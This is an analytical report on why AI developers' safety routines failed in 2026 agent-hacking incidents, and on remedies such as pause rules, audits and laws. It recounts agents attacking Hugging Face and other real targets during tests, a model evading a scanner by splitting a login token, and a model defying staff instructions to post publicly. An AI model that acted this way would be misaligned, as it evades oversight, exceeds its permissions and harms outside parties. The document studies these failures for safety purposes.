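The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months. The company started reading the records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It already had the transcripts and a way to search them, so a lack of scientific knowledge did not cause the delay. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. If it had read a random 1% of these runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved. Reading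 10% would have raised that to only 47%. These sampling rates are hypothetical, but the calculation shows why occasional sampling is a poor way to find rare and serious behaviour.

Low priority does not explain Anthropic's gap well. In the spring, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It had also extended its monitoring of agents inside the company. Yet in August, it wrote that "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. Because leaders had provided people and time and accepted delays, this omission is better evidence for the influence of routines than anything in OpenAI's report, though the account comes from the company itself.

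Anthropic distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's in two ways. It wrote that it had found them through its own review, whereas Hugging Face had discovered OpenAI's attack, and that Claude had used an open connection, while OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. Both statements are true, but they reflect less well on Anthropic than they seem to, because its review began only after OpenAI's announcement and an open connection is easier to find and close than an unknown flaw.

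The company also changed its explanation. On 30 July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, it no longer thought they were only operational issues, and said the models had also reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and acted recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 had talked itself out of the correct conclusion that it was on the real internet. A third model, used only for research, stopped when it realised its target was real. Better routines would have closed the connection, but they would not by themselves have made the first two models stop.

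### Explanations for the breach

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach an outlier, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it lists are impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignments. The combination may well have been rare, since OpenAI reported in July that it had found nothing else of similar severity in its records. Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems also fits, because a service meant to deliver software unexpectedly connected hundreds of agents that were supposed to be kept separate.

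But the individual conditions were common. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Agents had used the message board since May, and that month they had also reached Hugging Face through a different route, in research that OpenAI considers unconnected with the July attack. When conditions like these are present for weeks, a harmful combination becomes much more likely, even if nobody could have predicted the exact one.

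Some staff told *Wired* that release pressure was to blame. The strongest evidence for this is in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives, warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said that no further security measures followed. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, which are better evidence than an interviewee's recollection.

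On this account, leaders knew about the undone task and chose speed, so the gap in monitoring did not come only from a habit that everyone had overlooked. OpenAI responded that it takes all security concerns seriously but acknowledged that it needed to improve its security practices faster.

Release pressure does not fully explain what happened, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the hacking. Pressure to release other models could have contributed indirectly, for instance if the staff who might have extended the monitors were busy with a launch. Such pressure could also explain why OpenAI resumed its hacking tests only two days after taking a compromised service offline, but the technical report gives no reason for that decision.

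OpenAI accepted long delays once the harm was public. Four days after the company's announcement, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that OpenAI's written policy may have required a temporary pause in development. The same day, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It later paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Leaders were therefore able to put safety ahead of the schedule, but if the employees' account is right, an emailed warning had not been enough to make them do so.

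Outside researchers who reported security flaws also had trouble getting a response. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, told the *Times* that his team's report sat untouched in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of security. OpenAI fixed the flaw once those engineers knew about it, but they had not learned of it through the official programme, much as the leaders handling the outage had not learned of the message board.

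At a briefing on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), he considered this a potential factor in some of the recent incidents but did not say which. His remarks add little evidence, but they match what OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted about their tests. They also draw attention to the period before release, when a company may know least about what a model will do.

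Chan's criticism is most convincing on containment and monitoring. He also mentioned models running with their "cyber safeguards off", but companies have to turn off some of those safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is. Requiring every internal model to have all the protections of a public one would make such tests misleading.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect stronger controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's maker did not know about, so no checklist could have included them. Alignment researchers also cannot yet train a model that reliably stops when it should. These are good reasons to have several independent protections, but they do not explain why OpenAI ran these tests without the monitors it already had.

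### What one incident can prove

The breach shows that a company can have a working safeguard, spend heavily on it, and still leave it out of a setting where it is badly needed. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether companies are more likely to leave out safety work than other engineering work.

One case is also not enough to rank the causes. OpenAI might have avoided the breach by repairing its training tasks, following up the observation in May, stopping the test on 27 June, or extending its monitoring. If any one of these steps would have been enough, then each omission was a cause, and it makes little sense to ask which one caused most of the harm. People who favour different remedies can all cite the same incident as support.

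METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With enough detail about each incident, researchers could check whether escapes are more common in settings without live monitoring, though they would have to allow for the fact that incidents are also harder to detect in those settings. Any list made before 23 July would also be missing Anthropic's three incidents.

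Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff knew and did during the Hugging Face incident also comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 full transcripts, but AI agents that they describe as often unreliable did much of the analysis. OpenAI limited their work to what the agents did, which excluded how the company had investigated and what it planned to change. They therefore could not check who knew about the message board in May, or why on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. Without them, readers cannot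 tell whether anyone had told the agents which systems were off limits.

Two of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had worked on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, and he says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a joint letter, the three wrote that current staff were afraid to speak up and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

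Courts and prosecutors may obtain records that researchers cannot. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the incident, and that other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. The most useful records would be the on-call notes from 27 June and any messages about resuming the tests on 7 July.

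## Changes companies and researchers have made to engineering routines

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed what its on-call staff should do when they cannot tell whether an alert is serious. Companies have also turned past failures into tests or given ethics staff and product teams the same goals, and researchers have built reminders into software that developers already use. A company can announce a change without adopting it, or adopt it without learning whether it prevents harm. Evidence that a change works is harder to find than evidence that a company announced or adopted it, partly because researchers have run few controlled experiments in companies.

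### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitoring programs check what agents write and do during training and testing. When a program detects something worrying, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, according to its technical report. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI meets both limits, the activity stops within about an hour of detection.

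Under the new rule, an engineer who wants a test to continue after an alert needs evidence that the alert is wrong. Previously, an engineer who wanted to stop a test needed evidence of danger. By the new standard, responders should have paused the hacking test on 27 June, because the alert was accurate. But the rule depends on what responders consider a false alert, and someone looking for a human intruder might have dismissed this one.

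A simple calculation shows when the reversal makes sense. Let p be the chance, after half an hour of investigation, that the alert is real. Let H be the harm to expect if a real problem continues, and C the cost of a pause. Pausing costs less on average when:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and a real problem would cause an expected $10 million in harm. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above 1%. A responder who puts that chance at 20% and lets the test run accepts an expected loss of $2 million to save $100,000. If the expected harm were only $200,000, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and pausing whenever there was doubt would waste money. This is a good reason to apply the rule only to the most severe alerts.

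False alarms could still be expensive. For example, a training run on 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each would cost $30,000 an hour. Suppose the monitor sends ten false pages a week, and each one that staff fail to clear in time pauses the run for four hours. If they clear none, the run is idle for 40 of the week's 168 hours, at a cost of $1.2 million. If they clear eight, it loses eight hours and $240,000. Pausing a short test would cost far less.

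The expense gives a company a reason to build better monitors and faster ways of checking alerts, but it may also lead tired staff to dismiss alerts too quickly, especially after nine false ones in a row. OpenAI wrote in August that its wider response to the breach, which included a pause in training, had brought significant costs and delays to its research. It gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot work out the expense of the rule itself.

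On 19 July, a pause under the rule within an hour of the alert would have come before agents read the company's stored secrets. But responders did not yet know that the alert came from the hacking tests, so they could not have paused them. OpenAI is therefore developing tools to find and stop tests by type. Its plan after the breach included changes already in force and others it had only started.

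| Change | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Pages at any hour for the most severe alerts, followed by a pause if doubt remains after 30 minutes | In force |
| Automatic shutdown of a test when nobody answers the page | In development |
| Tools to stop all tests of one type across the company | In development |
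| Written triggers that specify which behaviour staff must escalate | In development |
| Clear rules on who may pause, isolate or restart work | Promised |

The escape of 20 September is the best public evidence of how the new arrangements work. The reviewer responded quickly, which was an improvement on the summer, but because the automatic stop failed, the run continued for five times as long as the rule allows for deciding on a severe alert. The reports do not include the monitor's severity rating for this alert. Even so, a time limit on people's decisions is of little use if they cannot stop the run quickly.

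The rule also has no effect when a monitor raises no alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

### Tests built from failures

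When software engineers fix a bug, they often write a test so that it can't return unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes applying this practice to a model's behaviour. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and the company's existing tests had not caught several things the model then did.

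In one case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its test environment so it could post there. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for sending a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, and it wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

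OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step may look harmless alone. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

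That judgement is debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and only a timeout prevented damage. OpenAI also gives no counts, and a replay does not always reproduce the model's behaviour.

A bigger weakness is that the company apparently tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. It could have set some failures aside for testing, but a company needs many recorded failures before a good result on such a test means much. Suppose it had recorded 30 failures, used 20 to design the safeguards and tested the safeguards on the other ten. Even if they caught all ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, because safeguards that miss 26% of failures would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 20.

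OpenAI reports that better scores on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, and that it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access. This is some evidence of an effect, but the company changed the model, the monitor and the users' controls together, so its account doesn't show how much the new tests contributed.

The improvement was also limited to one part of the company. OpenAI had not extended its new monitor to the hacking tests when it published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

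After the breach, OpenAI built another test to measure how often models attack systems outside their task. It is also expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the impossible tasks that led agents to look for ways out, but a model could learn to call every hard task broken. To prevent this, someone would still have to check which tasks are really broken.

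### Shared goals and engineers for ethics teams

Rules and tests may have little effect if the people responsible for a product have no reason to act on the results. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Five of the companies sold to businesses and three ran social media. Most participants were engineers, product managers or researchers, and 21 of the 26 worked on AI ethics full-time.

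Some participants' companies had made ethics work routine by requiring an ethics review before release, alongside reviews of privacy, security and accessibility. In several cases, staff had added fairness or toxicity measures to the platform engineers used to compare versions of a product, so the measures appeared automatically. But one participant said of such a measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures was told before a big launch that the findings would not change the launch date.

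To close this gap, the study recommends that ethics staff and product teams share formal goals, written into the system the product team already uses to set its targets. Some participants had tried this with joint performance indicators. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives, a shared goal raises the product engineer's reward for safety work, so the engineer should do more of it. The goal will help only to the extent that the indicator measures something useful.

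Ahlawat and colleagues also recommend giving ethics teams their own engineers. A team that can build a fix itself does not have to persuade a product manager to lend an engineer for a month, and product teams are more willing to cooperate when the work takes little of their time and effort. Without such staff, people often coordinate between teams informally. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes practitioners who took on "bridging" roles between teams, beyond their job descriptions, to get fairness work done.

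Another recommendation is to track what happens after a warning. Suppose a company runs a bias measure on 1,000 product updates, 40 cross the threshold, and the company releases 36 of those 40 anyway. The warnings stopped at most four releases, though the measure may have had more influence if engineers repaired other updates before submitting them. Companies could easily use records they already keep to count the flagged updates they release, and this count would be much more informative than the number of products reviewed.

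Participants had tried many of these ideas, but the study cannot show that they work. It doesn't compare teams with and without shared goals, and companies that give an ethics team engineers probably differ in other ways too, such as how much their leaders support the team. A dedicated engineer can also help only while the team exists, and several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before the study began or after their interviews.

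The study found that leaders' backing matters more for organisational changes than for technical ones. Ethics staff could often add a measure to shared software if one team agreed, but they needed leaders' support to introduce a compulsory release review. This limits how much routines can explain, because staff cannot by themselves create the routines that can stop a launch.

### Checklists and reminders inside developers' tools

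Introducing a checklist takes fewer resources than creating a new team. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) presents one developed through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The checklist covers six stages of a project, from the first idea to changes after launch. Most of its items ask people to discuss something, such as which groups the system could harm, and it sets no minimum score for a product.

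Participants hoped that a checklist would protect people who raise problems. One described having to be the "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for objections. Others wanted a way to stop a launch without becoming known as troublemakers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule may offer similar protection, since an engineer who pauses a run is only following procedure. Participants had seen formal checks work for accessibility. Their colleagues once released products that disabled people could not use, but after the company introduced the checks, such problems did block a release.

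They also worried that teams would do only the minimum needed to tick each item. Experience in aviation supports this worry. Airlines had used checklists for years before a series of crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study how crews used them. Pilots skipped items or ran several together when they thought another check covered the same thing. The researchers concluded that the list was only part of the problem and that airlines needed to fit it to their own procedures and culture.

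AI teams have a similar problem. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines that often do not suit a team's product or way of working. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations how they would adapt the 2020 checklist. Only three had used it before, so most answers were about what people expected to do.

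Adapting the list took work because participants had to remove irrelevant items, add legal requirements and turn broad questions into tasks for particular people. One participant liked the question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. This participant preferred to add fairness questions to existing privacy reviews because staff were tired of reviews. That makes the questions harder to avoid, but reviewers may treat fairness as a minor part of privacy.

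Nobody was sure who was responsible for the adapted checklist or who should decide that an item was complete. Most participants expected a product manager to adapt it, and some wanted a separate approver. Several valued the discussion more than the finished list, because talking made colleagues aware of harms they had not considered. That benefit is plausible, but neither study measured whether products became fairer.

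Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, ran one of the few experiments on a tool of this kind. They first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing a prompt, but none of the six without that expertise did. The Farsight tool appears beside the window where a developer writes. It shows the news reports of AI incidents that most closely match the prompt, and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application and whom it could harm.

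The experiment had 42 participants in three equal groups. Each person spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from a program that summarises emails. They then looked for harms in a toxic-text filter, either with Farsight, with a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or with a document that combined two published guides. Finally, they listed harms without help again, for a program that summarises articles. Compared with their first lists, Farsight users named 2.42 more harms on average and Farsight Lite users 3.00 more, while people who had read the document named 0.14 fewer.

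This is better evidence than an interview because it compares what people did before and after using each tool. But it measures the number of harms, not their importance. Average ratings of likelihood and severity did not change, and the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so the study could easily have missed a difference in quality. The main statistical test also compared each group's change with zero, not with the other groups' changes.

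Participants did the final task in the same session in which they had used the tool, and on a similar program. The study therefore cannot show whether developers would still think of more harms a month later, when the alert had become familiar and a deadline was close. Farsight also does not help fix the problems it finds. Wang and colleagues showed that a tool can make people more aware of harms, which is a useful first step, but a company would still need to check whether the tool changed any applications.

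### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries look for hazards before an accident instead of waiting for failures they can turn into tests. One method is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control, they ask how it could lead to a loss. Someone might fail to use it when needed, use it when it does harm, use it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The analysts then look for possible causes of each failure.

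At a company that runs hacking tests, one control would be an on-call engineer's power to stop a test. An analyst would ask why the engineer might not use it when needed. One possible reason is that another team saw the danger but didn't tell the engineer, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI. The analyst could have found this weakness without predicting which software the agents would attack. But it is easier to pick out in hindsight, because a full analysis may produce hundreds of such possibilities and someone has to decide which to fix.

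Researchers have tried these methods on AI. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about STPA and about failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each step of a process could fail. The practitioners thought both could give their work useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to systems that turn text into images and found hazards in the handling of data and in the interactions between development teams, which a test of the finished model could miss. The second study shows that the methods can find problems in AI systems, but not that they find more than experienced staff would have found without them.

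A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through hacking. The developer would list the ways the model could cause harm, choose tasks that represent them, and show that the model fails those tasks. OpenAI could not have used this argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at its highest level of cyber capability. It would have had to argue that its safeguards were strong enough, which is harder to prove because an attacker needs only one weakness.

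Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk resembles a safety case. The company has continued to produce risk reports, so it has adopted something close to the safety case method. This does not show that the reports prevent harm.

### Embedded and independent safety staff

Safety work can become paperwork when it is built into ordinary engineering. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not prevent the failure, and the review criticised it for approving the work without checking it properly.

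Safety staff who depend on product managers may also stop raising problems that those managers do not want to hear about, and Ahlawat and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their participants got results by presenting ethics as legal compliance or product quality. This worked for faults that annoyed many users, but much less well for harms to small groups. One product manager said that fairness work had virtually no chance if it carried no near-term legal risk and clearly hurt the product's results. Several participants narrowed their requests in advance because they expected the product team to refuse.

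A separate team can be just as weak. One participant had belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look for colleagues willing to work with it. Teams within engineering groups heard about plans earlier and could choose their work accordingly. Distance also caused resentment. Some product teams made decisions about ethics without consulting the specialists, who then had to redo the work.

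The arguments on each side mostly concern different tasks. People who repair training environments or maintain tests need access to the code and the trust of the engineers who use it, so it makes sense for them to work on the same team. Deciding whether a bad result should stop a release requires authority and some independence from the release schedule. A company could embed the people who do the repairs and maintenance in engineering teams, and give the release decision to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. This would not prevent box-ticking, but it would make it harder for a product manager to ignore a test that found a problem.

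OpenAI will have to decide who may restart a paused run. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed its response to the breach, but neither is likely to be available every time an engineer wants to resume a test at night. If the research team can approve its own restart, the pause may end as soon as the person facing the deadline feels reassured.

A company could compare the two arrangements by planting the same faults in several projects, then having embedded staff review some and a separate team review the others. It would count how many faults each group found and how many the engineers then repaired. Embedded staff would need more authority if they found more faults but got fewer repaired, and the separate team would need better access to the code if it found fewer.

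## Outside testing, audits and legal duties

A product manager may find it harder to ignore a warning from a regulator than one from a colleague. But a company can also satisfy a regulator by writing better documents without changing how its engineers work. To find out which happens more often, researchers would ideally compare a concern that the law covers with similar concerns that it does not.

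### What privacy law suggests

Privacy comes closest to such a comparison. It ranked first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to compare responsible AI concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The rankings of most other concerns varied between surveys. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of them, but both ranked below reliability, safety and accountability in the other two.

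In interviews, European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and many had learned about it through the GDPR. Practitioners also said they mention legal risk when they want managers to pay for responsible AI work. This argument works best at companies that already have legal and compliance departments. This fits what Ali and colleagues heard from ethics staff, who thought privacy had more formal checks than their own field.

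None of this proves that the law caused the ranking. The earliest studies in the review date from 2019, after the GDPR took effect, so there is no earlier ranking for comparison. Public concern could also explain both the laws and the ranking. One of the four surveys found that the general public gave privacy even more weight than practitioners did, and people who worry about privacy can press legislators and companies to protect it. Voluntary guidance may have some effect too, since Australian practitioners in several studies had learned about fairness and accountability from their government's AI Ethics Principles.

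The surveys also measured what practitioners consider important, which may differ from what they do. Many practitioners don't understand the basics of privacy methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can pick out one person's data. In finance and healthcare, fairness tests are still required without enough staff to run them, despite laws against discrimination.

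Privacy rules can interfere with other safety tasks. In every healthcare study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. A clinician might have noticed a dangerous recommendation that an engineer would miss. The law probably draws attention to a concern, but a company still needs people with the skill and time to act on it.

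### Audits of a whole company

A system card lists the tests a company finished, so outsiders need other records to learn what it left undone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts access to such records. Besides testing models, auditors would examine how a company uses AI internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. They would interview staff and see records of training, governance and how computing power is allocated. An auditor with this access could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team received the 20% of computing power it was promised.

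Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

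At the invented company, an auditor who can use only the models might repeat the locked-folder test and confirm the result. With access to planning documents and job records, the auditor could discover that the company had also listed a log test and run it once.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An auditor who visited once a year could easily miss a changed default setting like the one behind Anthropic's mislabelled results. Their proposal therefore combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident.

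Many of the 48 contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote audits. AVERI, lead author Miles Brundage's organisation, endorsed an Illinois audit bill in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The contributors' interest in the outcome doesn't make the proposal wrong. The proposal relies on comparisons with financial auditing and product testing because no one has yet completed an AI audit at the higher levels.

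### Testing on the company's timetable

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more experience testing unreleased models than most outside bodies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Indian Express, reports that AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, and that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. If so, outside testing changes some of the companies' engineering work as well as their documents.

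A British government figure seems to support him. AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safety rules on almost any subject. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The figure is weak evidence of AISI's influence, because the department oversees the institute and companies might have strengthened their safeguards without AISI's help.

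The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how outside testing can remain unfinished. AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version before the launch. Transformer reports that OpenAI's own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it was releasing the model with its strongest safeguards to date. Both statements may be true, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's account.

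The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes the missing check to a configuration issue in the version AISI received, so lack of time was not the immediate cause. The release schedule still mattered, because OpenAI could have corrected the configuration and waited for a second test. It had no duty to wait, and a government tester that cannot delay a launch is in much the same position as the ethics staff who found problems shortly before a release.

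In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several AISI staff were on sick leave because of stress. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of the report, four sources blamed tight testing deadlines. SBS News' Korean summary, *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, adds that staff were also worried about how fast the technology was spreading and improving, so a longer testing period would relieve only part of the strain.

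Outside testers also depend on companies for access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations had the model. The White House later asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Because AISI's access is voluntary, it can be lost for political reasons unrelated to engineering.

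Some test results arrive too late to affect a launch. On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI could still use the finding to improve its monitoring or its next model. AISI has had trouble with its own routines too. It published an incident report about an agent's unauthorised behaviour during one of its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

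### Duties that create recurring work

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) says that most measures for managing the risks of frontier AI were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Britain still relies on requests. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). In the United States and the European Union, several duties and commitments will require companies to carry out certain tasks repeatedly.

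| Rule | Recurring work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Keep a published safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Keep a published safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Commission an independent audit every year | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits begin in 2028 |
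| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Maintain an internal safety team and an outside auditor | Both due by 31 December 2026, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are likely to affect engineers most directly. A company with 72 hours to report an incident needs someone who can decide, even at a weekend, whether an alert counts as one. That person would have to hear about alerts from every team. At OpenAI, by contrast, news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it in time. A reporting duty gives a company a reason to get its teams to share information, but it may also tempt staff to classify a doubtful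 event as harmless.

Such a duty does little to prevent the first failure. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company had still not used its monitors on the hacking tests. This one failure does not show that the law has no effect, because the law may have improved practice elsewhere.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and about what it would cost to delay a $30,000-an-hour training run by 33 hours. A company that considered only the fine might choose to pay it. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. For a company with $20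 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, enough to justify a long pause.

But the EU rules may not cover the tests that went wrong in 2026. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a company could meet its duties for released models and still leave agents unmonitored during internal tests.

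Illinois's law is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows the framework it publishes, but the first audits are more than a year away, and developers now release new models every few months.

The White House deadlines come sooner, but the companies agreed to them voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to have auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors who start on time may therefore have no agreed standard to audit against at first.

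### Making a duty more than paperwork

The case for legal duties is strongest where a good method exists and companies do not use it, because more research would do little to change that. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the *2026 Singapore Consensus* that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they want stronger incentives and accountability as well as more research. The document is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, some of them from frontier developers. Their clearest example is the prevention of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They consider the science there comparatively mature and think progress depends mainly on common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

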